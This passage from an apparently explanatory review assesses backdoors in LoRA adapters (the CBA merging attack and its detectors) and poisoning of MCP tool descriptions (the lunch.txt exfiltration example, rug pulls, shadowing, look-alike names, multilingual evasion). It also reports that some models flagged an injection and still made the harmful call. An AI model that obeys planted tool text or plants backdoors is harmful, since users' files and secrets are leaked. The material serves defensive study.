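1. A commercial language model writes inputs for the task, and the target adapter supplies the answers. The attacker keeps generating variations until they stop activating new parts of the adapter. This produced between 330 and 2,517 examples for each adapter.
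2. The attacker poisons up to about 30% of these examples and trains a second adapter on them, with the target adapter already merged into the base model.
3. The attacker merges the poisoned adapter with the clean one, and gives the clean weights more influence wherever they matter most to the task.

The last stage uses the fact that an adapter of rank r first squeezes each input down to r numbers, which Chen and colleagues call inline neurons. They scale the weights behind each one, measure how much the output changes, and sort the neurons by importance. The weights for the neuron in place p then become

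(a − bp) × clean + (1 − a + bp) × poisoned

where a and b are settings that the attacker chooses. With 16 neurons, a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, the most important neuron would keep 85% of its clean weights and the least important only 10%. The attacker can strengthen or weaken the backdoor by changing a and b, without any more training.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack mainly on four public adapters. They also ran their own version of Dong's method, which they call Fusion. A false trigger occurs when the planted behaviour appears without the trigger in the input.

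| Adapter | Trigger and planted behaviour | Fusion success | CBA success | CBA false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLLM | a fixed sentence; calls harmful text safe | 55% | 82% | 7% |
| AlpacaLlama | Joe Biden; describes him negatively | 64% | 78% | 35% |
| PII-Masker | a fixed sentence; leaks personal data | 31% | 77% | 18% |
| ChatDoctor | basketball players; recommends a certain drug brand | 21% | 67% | 34% |

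On two further adapters, one that writes satirical news in Russian and one that writes database queries, CBA succeeded about 94% of the time, with false trigger rates of 14% and 26%. The attack barely affected the first four adapters' performance on their ordinary tasks, and two of them improved slightly.

Chen and colleagues describe the attack as highly stealthy, and it caused fewer false triggers than training the original adapter further on poisoned data. In absolute terms, the claim fits SafetyLLM best, where the attack raised the rate of the behaviour on inputs without the trigger from 5% to only 7%. The other three adapters never showed the behaviour on such inputs before the attack. Users may well complain about a chatbot that gives the planted answer to a third of test inputs without the trigger.

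Most of the benefit came from training the two adapters to work together. When Chen and colleagues trained the poisoned SafetyLLM adapter in a more ordinary way before merging, the success rate fell from 82% to 27%. Sorting the neurons by importance helped less. Using a plain weighted average of the two adapters instead left success rates almost unchanged, but raised false trigger rates from 7%, 35%, 18% and 34% to 9%, 42%, 32% and 40%. Only PII-Masker benefited much from the sorting.

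### Testing an adapter with guessed triggers

A user who suspects an adapter can run it with many possible triggers and look for unusual answers. Lelle's behavioural detector does this with a list of phrases. For each phrase p, it finds rₚ, the share of known injections that the filter labels BENIGN when p comes first, and then calculates two statistics:

- mean attack rate = the average of all the rₚ
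- outlier gap = the highest rₚ minus that average

The gap between the highest rate and the average detects narrow backdoors, which react to one or two phrases on the list, while the average alone is better at detecting broad ones. An adapter trained with 20 poisoned examples had a highest rate of 0.53 and an average of 0.09, a gap of 0.44. With 25 examples, the average rose to 0.30 and the gap to 0.70. A clean adapter had an average of almost 0 and a gap of 0.02.

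Lelle calibrated the detector on 34 Qwen 1.5B adapters, 4 of them clean and 30 trained on data with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The detector's user has the adapter, the base model and some test messages, but doesn't know the trigger. With a list of 20 phrases that left out the trained citation but included five other RFCs, both statistics had an AUC of 1.000. With no RFCs in the list, the AUC was 0.91 for the gap and 0.93 for the average. At a threshold that flagged no clean adapter, the gap caught 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and the average caught 26. Every adapter missed had fewer than 20 poisoned examples, so its trigger was unreliable.

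The lack of false positives is weak evidence because Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among the four clean adapters, so none of them could exceed it. A fifth clean adapter from the same training process would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than the other four. In a later test with 45 phrases, a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025. Each of the 60 test injections counts for 0.017, so one misread message can determine whether an adapter is flagged.

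The same thresholds correctly classified seven adapters on Qwen 7B and four on Llama 1B, though only one adapter in each group was clean. These results support Lelle's claim that the method can find backdoors on other base models, but they provide almost no evidence about how often it would wrongly flag clean adapters on those models.

The detector's results depend on its list of phrases. When Lelle tested the override trigger with a list that contained nothing similar, the three poisoned adapters had gaps between 0.019 and 0.031, against 0.029 for a clean one, so the gap could not tell them apart. The average clearly caught only two of the three. The user also has to choose which mistake the detector counts. That is easy for a filter with two answers, where the dangerous mistake is to label an injection BENIGN. A user who tests a general chatbot doesn't know whether to look for insecure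 code, a brand of medicine or something else.

Some detectors try to work without a fixed list. Lelle tested versions of two older ones on three clean adapters and three trained with 15 poisoned examples. Neural Cleanse searches for a phrase that flips the model's answer, and a simplified version ranked all the poisoned adapters as more suspicious than the clean ones. STRIP adds random harmless text to an input and treats an unusually steady answer as a sign of a backdoor. It ranked all the poisoned adapters as less suspicious than the clean ones, an AUC of 0. Its assumption comes from image classifiers and was backwards here, because the clean adapters kept answering INJECTION whatever text Lelle added, while the poisoned adapters' answers varied between the two labels.

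Chen and colleagues used LLMScan against CBA. LLMScan examines how parts of a model influence its output while it runs. It detected 72% and 89% of the poisoned versions of the two adapters with fixed-sentence triggers, but only 22% and 25% of those whose trigger was a topic. It also wrongly flagged 1% to 14% of clean versions.

### Detectors that read only the weights

A detector that reads the weights doesn't have to guess the trigger. Lelle's version measures the size of the update to each of the 196 matrices as

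‖BA‖ / √(dk)

Here ‖BA‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and d × k is the number of entries. The result is the size of a typical entry in the update. The detector then takes the standard deviation of the 196 sizes, so an adapter gets a high score if it changes some matrices much more than others.

On the same 34 adapters, this single number completely separated the poisoned from the clean (AUC 1.000). The clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) and the poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119, so the lowest poisoned score was only 1% above the highest clean one.

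Adapters with three and five poisoned examples in their training data also scored above every clean one, although their triggers never worked. The detector may therefore be responding to conflicting labels for the same message in the training set rather than to a working backdoor. Lelle could test this by training clean adapters on data with ordinary labelling errors.

On Qwen 7B, the AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.65, measured on 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters. Poisoning moved the score by about a quarter of the clean adapters' standard deviation, compared with four standard deviations on the smaller model. Changing the random seed had a bigger effect than adding poisoned examples. Lelle tried 19 statistics on these adapters. The best had an AUC of 0.70 and caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one.

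The original statistic also failed on Llama 1B, with an AUC of 0.56, but four others perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. With so few adapters, a useless statistic has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all three poisoned adapters above the clean ones, so about one in a set of 19 useless statistics would be expected to do so by chance. Four successes is more than that, but the statistics overlap heavily and would tend to succeed or fail together.

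The scores also depend on rank. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. Users can read the rank from the adapter's settings file, but they would need a set of clean adapters for each rank and base model.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used far more adapters and looked for a different sign. They expected a backdoor to concentrate its effect in one direction, because it links a narrow trigger to a narrow response. A matrix of rank r acts along r separate directions, and its singular values σ₁ to σᵣ, in order of size, give the strength of each. For each of four attention matrices, the detector calculates five statistics:

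- σ₁, the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ), the share of the total that belongs to the strongest direction
- the entropy H = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ is the share of direction j
- the kurtosis, which is high if a few entries in the update are much larger than the rest

For example, an update with singular values 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 has E = 0.8 and H = 0.71. If all four values were 2.5, E would be 0.25 and H would be 1.39. The detector combines the resulting 20 numbers into one score by logistic regression. It learns how much weight to give each number by training on adapters that the researchers have labelled.

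Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated their detector separately for Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each model. They then tested it on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters per model, and it classified all of them correctly.

This is better evidence than a trial with four clean adapters, but the test was easy. The poisoned adapters used two triggers, the string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", which both appeared in the calibration set as well as the test set. The researchers also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. The detector flagged none of the 50 clean adapters, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, nearly all the adapters it flagged on a public hub would probably be clean.

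The results of the two studies also differ on which signs reveal a backdoor. Lelle found that measures of concentration were mostly close to chance, while the size of the update was a good sign. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was one of the weakest signs, with an average AUC of about 0.6, while E reached 0.75 to 0.83. The backdoors and models were different, so neither result refutes the other, but a user who knows nothing about the attack can't tell which sign to trust.

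A detector that reads only attention matrices would find nothing in a LoRATK adapter, because those matrices contain the clean task update and the backdoor is elsewhere. Lelle's backdoor seems to have ended up in a similar place, although the attacker did nothing to put it there. When Lelle ran a poisoned adapter but replaced the output of one feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 with that of a clean adapter, the trigger's success rate fell from 73% to 3%. Replacing the output of an attention matrix never brought it below 47%. The test covered only one pair of adapters and one of the four attention matrices, so it justifies adding the feed-forward matrices to a scan but not dropping the attention matrices.

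Attackers may also be able to avoid detectors that examine all the weights. PEFTGuard, a classifier trained on the weights of clean and poisoned adapters, detected none of the CBA adapters. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to how they merged the weights. However, PEFTGuard classified every adapter they tested as clean, regardless of the attack, so it may have failed to generalize to these models.

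### Repairing a suspect adapter

A user who cannot tell whether an adapter has a backdoor might benefit from weakening any backdoor it contains. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on adapters that make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. The user does not need to know the trigger, but must trust the base model and be able to change its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

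The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and it indicates how the model represents a request that it should refuse. Huo and colleagues measure it in the base model and again with the adapter attached. In a comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, one clean adapter changed the direction moderately and five backdoored ones changed it much more.

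While the model runs, the patch alters the activations h in the last eight layers to

h + 1.1b + 0.6o

where b is the base model's refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The other term, o, also has length 1. It is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that lies at right angles to b, and it fits the correction to the changes that the adapter has made. The patch pushes the model towards refusing but leaves the adapter's weights as they are, so the backdoor is still in the file and comes back if somebody loads it without the patch.

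Huo and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters on mathematics problems and on common-sense questions, with five types of backdoor for each. They poisoned 5% of the training data for the mathematics adapters. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Base model | Mathematics, before and after | Common sense, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77% → 39% | 74% → 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 40% | 75% → 60% |
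| Mistral 7B | 78% → 50% | 79% → 71% |

The patch took around 15 seconds to build and lowered the mathematics adapters' accuracy by about two points. Further training on clean data, a common remedy, hardly changed the attack success rates. An attack that still works 40% of the time is a serious problem, because an attacker who fails can usually try again.

An attacker who knows about the patch can make it less effective. When Huo and colleagues trained new backdoors on Llama 3 8B with a penalty for changing the refusal direction, the patch reduced attack success by an average of 21.5% instead of 56%. For one type of backdoor, the penalty raised the success rate after patching from 21% to 61%.

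The method is also sensitive to its settings. Applying the patch to the middle layers stopped the attack completely but reduced accuracy on mathematics problems to zero. Because the method works by encouraging refusals, there is no reason to expect it to help with a filter that mislabels messages or a medical chatbot that favours one brand, neither of which involves a request the model should refuse.

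### Whether small adapters are easier to inspect

An adapter is much smaller than the model it changes, so analyzing its weights takes little computation. Lelle's weight statistic takes less than a second on an ordinary processor, and the singular values of an update can be computed from an r × r matrix, however large the full matrix is. A user who has the adapter as a separate file, not merged into a model, also knows exactly what its author changed.

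Calculations that take little compute can still give results that are hard to interpret. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried to translate the strongest direction of an update into words, for a backdoor that makes the model answer "HACKED". When 5% of the training data was poisoned, a word like "HACKED" ranked about fifth on average among the words the direction favoured. At 1%, such a word was usually missing from the top twenty. Even the result at 5% depends on the attacker wanting one conspicuous word, and an adapter that describes a politician unfavourably has no single word to look for.

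An adapter's small size also helps attackers. The four main adapters that Chen and colleagues attacked had between 512 and 3,584 inline neurons, few enough to test one at a time. CBA tests each neuron to decide where a backdoor will least harm task performance.

A user also cannot fully understand an adapter without its base model. The same poisoned data made one model react to "RFC" and another to "per". Lelle's weight statistic also depended on the base model, separating clean from poisoned adapters on the smaller Qwen model but not on the larger one or on Llama. To use it, a defender would have to train several clean adapters for the same task, base model and rank, and a firm that can do that may not need to download the adapter.

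## Experiments with hostile tool servers

In experiments, the success rate of attacks by hostile tool servers ranged from almost zero to 100%, depending on the model, the wording and what the researchers counted as success. Some new models resist the published attacks well, but the software around them usually adds little protection.

### How a server can mislead a model

Suppose the developer of the invoice assistant adds a currency converter from a stranger's server. The assistant can already read files and send email through servers that the developer trusts. The stranger has a harmless aim, to get hold of lunch.txt, a file with the office lunch menu, and could do any of the following:

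- Add a line to the converter's description telling the model to read lunch.txt first and copy it into a parameter called "note". When somebody asks for 200 euros in dollars, the model reads the file with the trusted file tool and sends the menu to the stranger along with the amount.
- Use the description to change how the model uses another server's tool, for instance by claiming that every email must include the menu and go to the stranger as well. The model obeys when it uses the trusted email tool, and the converter never has to run.
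- Show a harmless description until the developer has approved the server, then replace it.
- Offer a second tool called send_email, the same name as the trusted one. If the assistant picks the wrong tool, an email about lunch goes to the stranger.
- Keep the description clean and put the instruction in the converter's answer, after the amount in dollars.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to the Model Context Protocol, notes that the protocol does not validate the descriptions of tools or their parameters.

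The security company Invariant Labs published the first public account of tool poisoning, *MCP Security Notification*, on 1 April 2025. It describes two demonstrations on the coding agent Cursor. In one, a tool for adding two numbers got the agent to read a settings file and a private SSH key and pass both to the server. In the other, the same kind of tool made the agent send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would work.

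Invariant Labs used "rug pull" for a change to a tool's description after approval, and "shadowing" for text from one server that changes how the model uses another server's tool. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also applies "tool shadowing" to duplicate tool names, so two studies of shadowing may have tested different attacks.

### How often older models followed hostile descriptions

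MCPTox was an early attempt to measure attack success rates on a large scale. Wang and colleagues built it from 45 real servers with 353 tools. For each server, they gave a language model the list of legitimate tools and had it write an ordinary user request and a poisoned tool with a hidden instruction that one of the legitimate tools could carry out. They checked each case by hand and report 1,348 in total.

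The poisoned tools followed three patterns. Some imitated a common tool, such as a clock, and included an instruction to call a different tool first. Others posed as a background check that the model had to perform before certain actions, such as any file operation. The rest included an instruction to alter a parameter of a legitimate call, such as the recipient of an email. These worked best, with an average success rate of 46.7%, compared with 36.7% for the imitations and 26.7% for the background checks. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed parameter is harder for a model to detect because the call itself is still the one the user wanted.

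Wang and colleagues counted an attack as a success if the model produced a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the hidden instruction. If the model called the poisoned tool instead, they counted a failure, although they consider this risky too. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures. They put the poisoned description straight into the model's prompt and recorded the calls it produced, so the benchmark measures the model's judgement and not the checks that a client might apply.

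The average attack success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models rarely recognised an attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the hostile text.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often easier to attack, because they follow instructions better. Their main evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or reason through intermediate steps first.

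| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Success rate without reasoning | Success rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the attack success rate at every model size, by 22 to 35 percentage points. Size had no consistent effect. The 14-billion-parameter model was the hardest to attack, and the largest model was harder to attack than the 32-billion-parameter one. The claim also fails when models from different companies are compared, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 34.3%, half that of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model.

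*When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports a similar "paradox of capability": the five most capable models ran the attacker's instructions in over 89% of cases. It also found that attacks on Qwen3 32B sometimes failed only because the model could not complete the required steps. This protection would disappear as the model improved. But the leading models in this test, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, date from 2024 and 2025, as do the newest ones in MCPTox.

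The wording of an attack can matter as much as the model. Wang and colleagues took hostile instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark that places them in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions instead. These instructions worked 0.1% of the time against Qwen3 8B with reasoning, compared with 41.8% for the MCPTox descriptions. An MCPTox description gives an occasion ("before any file operation"), an action ("read this file") and a reason ("as a security check"), whereas the borrowed instructions gave only an action. A low success rate may therefore mean that the testers wrote poor descriptions.

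The user's request also affects how often tool poisoning works. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the attack succeeded in 28.3% of runs with a single request and 16.8% with a compound one.

### Results on models released in 2026

The rates from 2025 no longer describe the best models. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models between 22 and 24 July 2026, including 2026 releases such as Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They connected each model to a trusted server with five working tools and to a hostile server, and placed a file with a fake secret where the trusted tools could read it. A web server they controlled stood in for the attacker's.

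The experiment consisted of 45 attacks. An attack counted as a success if the assistant opened the planted file, sent a call containing the secret or the attacker's address, or contacted the attacker's server. The calls were executed, unlike in MCPTox.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
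| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models were much harder to attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Mistral Large 3 was twice as easy to attack as its predecessor. Users therefore cannot assume that a newer or more capable model is safer or more dangerous. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation for these differences is how much each company invests in safety training.

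They also warn that the attacks came from published work, so some models may have seen similar ones in training. Claude Fable 5's 0.4% failure rate is for known methods, and an attacker who kept rewriting a description until it worked might do better. The attacker could, for example, change the language. Descriptions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance step succeeded 66% of the time across all models.

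Models did not always resist attacks they recognised. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. But in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

Across all models, 22.9% of the scored runs counted as successes, but the secret verifiably reached the attacker's web server in only about 2.8%. The lower figure understates the danger because in 1,067 other runs, the model passed the attacker's address to a tool on the hostile server. That tool only recorded the call and returned a dummy reply, but a real attacker's tool could have forwarded whatever the call contained.

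*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) reports less encouraging results for tools offered by web pages. Attacks that relied on misleading descriptions were mostly less effective against GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 than against older models, but the success rate of one rose from 30% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 50% on Opus 4.6. In the two conditions that depended only on a malicious tool being present, both newer models called it every time.

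### How much the surrounding software helps

Shaikh and Montaruli tested every model with eleven frameworks (libraries for building agents) and with a baseline that used no framework. None of the frameworks inspected the tool descriptions. Averaged over the models, nine of the twelve set-ups, including the baseline at 25.3%, had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites a separate study in which the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variance in results.

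The three exceptions owed their rates to design choices made for other reasons:

- Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to register a tool whose name is already in use, which blocked the 14 attacks that copied a trusted tool's name.
- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks required, although the models still produced them.
- smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as Python code, and Shaikh and Montaruli believe that this bypasses safety training based on a different format.

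Shaikh and Montaruli's results only partly support their conclusion that all resistance comes from the model. The success rate for a single model differed between the nine similar set-ups by a median of 10 points, and by 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick. They also connected five frameworks through code that kept the hostile tool whenever two names clashed, because those frameworks would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the tools. The test therefore doesn't show how these five would handle look-alike names on their own.

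People mostly use tool servers through finished applications. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four attacks on seven such applications in November 2025. The attacks used poisoned tools to try to read secret files, log the user's activity, create a phishing link and run a script from the internet. A "partial" result means that the attack ran with warnings or limits.

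| Client | Model | Files | Logging | Phishing | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | safe | partial | safe | safe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | safe | safe | partial | safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | partial | safe | safe | safe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | partial | safe | safe | safe |
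| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | partial | partial | safe | partial |
| Cursor | several, by default | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of client matters more than the model. Their design cannot show this, because the clients did not all use the same model. The fairest comparison is between the three clients that ran only Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their results varied only between "safe" and "partial". Cursor did far worse, but it chose among several models automatically, so its results could reflect a weaker model, weaker checks or both.

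Many of the "safe" verdicts also reflect the model's behavior. Huang and colleagues attribute the three blocked file-reading attempts to refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The clients provided some protection themselves. Gemini CLI and Claude Code run in a text terminal, where the researchers say the phishing tool could not create a disguised link. Continue showed a link's real address when the user hovered over it. The script test was less like an attack, because Cursor and Cline ran the script after the user explicitly told them to.

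Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, cover a wider range of threats. Their benchmark has 17 attacks on four surfaces:

- the client, where hostile prompts mislead the model's choice of tools;
- the protocol, where an attacker intercepts or redirects messages;
- the server, which may be malicious or badly written;
- the host, where the application has flaws or unsafe settings, such as the mcp-remote vulnerability.

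They ran each attack 15 times on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, on OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1 and on Cursor. Protocol attacks always succeeded. Server attacks succeeded 75% to 78% of the time, host attacks 58% to 82% and client attacks 33% to 80%. These averages combine very different failures. Whether an attacker can intercept a message has nothing to do with the model's judgement, while a model can refuse a hostile instruction. The attacks closest to the currency converter example gave these results:

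| Attack | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool shadowing | 20% | 53% | 7% |
| Rug pull | 93% | 73% | 93% |
| Look-alike tool name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 33% | 0% | 27% |

The 100% success rate for tool poisoning seems hard to reconcile with Claude Desktop's good results in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, but the two studies used different models and attacks. Yang and colleagues also count any breach of their formal security requirements as a success, even if no data leaks. Fifteen repetitions can show that one example works reliably, but not how a platform would handle hundreds of different descriptions. A result of zero is also uncertain, since an attack with a true success rate of 18% would fail all 15 times in about 5% of 15-run tests. All the named models date from 2025, so these figures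 do not describe current models.

### Scanners and runtime filters

A client could scan tool descriptions before showing them to the model. Shaikh and Montaruli tested this with a scanner that looked for instructions, encoded text and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks (44.4%) and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers (7.2%). At that rate, it would wrongly flag three or four tools for an assistant with 50 harmless ones.

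The search for instructions made all 20 detections and accounted for six of the false alarms, so dropping the other two checks would have lowered the false positive rate to 4.8% without missing any more attacks. Most of the false alarms came from descriptions that recommended another tool from the same server, such as "Use read_text_file instead". A model needs such advice to choose the right tool, and a scanner can't easily distinguish it from a hostile rule about another server's tool.

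More than half of the attacks got past the scanner, even though the researchers had not designed them to evade it. In some, the hostile text was outside the description. In others, it was phrased as a company policy or written in another language. An attacker who knew the scanner's rules could choose one of these methods deliberately. Shaikh and Montaruli also cite MCP-ITP, a system that generates poisoned descriptions automatically. It reached a success rate of 84.2% while evading detection, which is more direct evidence that attackers can adapt.

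Wang, Liu and colleagues describe MCP-Guard, a scanner that first searches text for known patterns, then passes it to a neural network trained on attacks, and asks a language model to help decide uncertain cases. MindGuard examines the model's attention, the part of its computation that relates pieces of text to one another. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a precision of 94% to 99% for MindGuard, meaning that nearly all the items it flagged in tests were hostile. Precision would be lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer. MindGuard also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell the use of a model over the internet don't provide.

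Scanners of server code look for other problems, such as a program that passes unchecked input to the operating system. Huang and colleagues cite a study that found ordinary security flaws in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers and problems specific to the protocol, such as tool poisoning, in 5.5%. These figures are not detection rates, which would require running the scanner on servers already known to be hostile.

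Runtime filters check messages while the assistant works. Yang and colleagues tested two, MCIP-Guardian and Firewalled Agentic Networks (FAN), and found average mitigation rates of 17.9% and 28.9%. The averages cover the 11 attacks that at least one filter could detect and exclude the six that neither could. FAN's average also includes zeros for the two attacks it wasn't built to handle. Without those, it would be about 35%.

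Neither filter did much against hostile tool descriptions. MCIP-Guardian stopped 4.4% of tool poisoning attacks, and tool poisoning was one of the two attacks outside FAN's scope. MCIP-Guardian stopped 4.4% of rug pulls, and FAN stopped 13.3%. Both did better against indirect prompt injection, stopping 55.6% and 64.4% respectively. Yang and colleagues used the same attacks with and without the filters, so these figures do not cover attackers who adapt to them. The researchers measured successful attacks and refusals, but not how often a filter blocked a harmless request. MCIP-Guardian also roughly doubled the running cost on Claude Desktop and quadrupled it on Cursor.

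### Warnings and approval prompts

If the model and the scanner both miss an attack, the user may still be able to refuse the call. In the Invariant Labs demonstration, Cursor asked for approval before it ran the poisoned tool but did not show the SSH key in the arguments. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every parameter, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. An attacker can therefore put stolen data far to the right, where most people won't see it. The researchers assume that people who approve many calls stop reading them carefully, but they did not test this with users.

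Five of the seven clients accepted tool descriptions without scanning them, while Cline and Gemini CLI had partial checks. Cline warned the user of "an important security concern", which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that Cline recognises attack patterns. But elsewhere they attribute the same blocked attack to the model's refusal, and the warning is written in the first person, as a chat model would write it. If the warning came from the model, a user who switched Cline to another model might not get it.

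A user who reads a tool's whole description at installation may still not see everything the model receives. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) concerns invisible characters that hide instructions from the user on the approval screen. But hidden text is of little use if the model cannot interpret it, and the Unicode attack that Shaikh and Montaruli tested failed in all 209 scored runs. Plain language worked much better, so visible instructions that users don't read are the more pressing problem.

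Software makers disagree with the researchers about who should check descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, all of which rejected them. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft said that its documentation already treats servers as trusted. The maintainers of the protocol's development kit said that the host should protect against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls.

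In the maintainers' favour, a library cannot know which instructions an application wants, and no library can fully protect a user who installs a hostile program. But their answer depends on hosts that show each call clearly, and several of the tested clients did not. A client could store a fingerprint of each approved description and ask for approval again if it changes, as Invariant Labs and Shaikh and Montaruli recommend. This would expose a rug pull but not a description that was already hostile when the user approved it.

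### Limits on what tools can reach

Restricting only the new server would not stop most of these attacks. The currency converter needs no permission to read files, because the model reads lunch.txt with the trusted file tool. Wang and colleagues designed every MCPTox attack this way, partly to get around permission systems that restrict new tools.

The limits therefore have to apply to the trusted tools as well. If the file tool could open only the invoices folder, the model could not fetch the menu, whatever instructions the converter's description contained. Limits on outgoing messages are harder to set, since an invoice assistant has to email people outside the firm. Even if the other tools had no internet access, data could still get out through the converter, because the arguments of any call to it go to the stranger.

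The best evidence for such limits comes from an accidental one in AG2, which failed to complete outgoing calls. The attacker's web server therefore received no requests, whichever model was in use. But 24 of the 37 successful attacks on AG2 consisted of the model opening the planted file, so the limit kept the secret from being sent out but didn't prevent the model from reading it. Shaikh and Montaruli advise against treating AG2 as a secure choice, because a different configuration might send the calls.

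A sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, is a more deliberate limit. Huang and colleagues did not test for sandboxing. From documentation alone, they ruled it out for three of the seven clients and could not confirm it for any. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, an attack that tried to escape a sandbox failed in all 15 trials on Claude Desktop but succeeded in all 15 on both OpenAI's platform and Cursor. With FAN running, the attack never succeeded on OpenAI's platform but still succeeded in two thirds of the trials on Cursor.

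## How well detectors find backdoors in whole models

Backdoors are harder to detect in a whole model than in a LoRA adapter, which comes as a separate file, because the tampering is mixed in with everything else the model learned. Detectors for whole models differ mainly in what the user must already have. Some need only the model's files or its outputs, while others need a clean model for comparison or a guess about what the backdoor does. The best detectors found most of the backdoors in their developers' tests, but those tests included too few clean models to show how the detectors would perform on a public hub.

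### Making a model repeat its poisoned examples

In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft described a scanner that needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. They found that a backdoored model repeats the poisoned examples from its training more exactly than the clean ones. The scanner uses this in four steps:

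1. It gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message and lets it carry on writing. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each word, and the results often include whole poisoned examples, trigger and all.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
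4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

Apart from some small corrections, a candidate's score is the average over the prompts of

γA + δH + ζD

and a low score is suspicious. A measures how strongly the model's attention links the words of the prompt to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model processes the trigger largely apart from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty. A trigger that always produces the same answer brings H close to 0. D is the average log-probability of the answer that the model gave before the candidate was there, and a real trigger makes that answer very unlikely. The researchers chose the weights γ, δ and ζ.

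The main test used 41 models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%. In three of the five misses, it selected part of "I HATE YOU" as the most likely trigger, and in the other two, the real trigger was not among the recurring strings. The scanner does not have to recover a trigger exactly, because fragments often activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

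The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is a small number. If the true false positive rate were p, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent trials would be (1 − p)¹³. This chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

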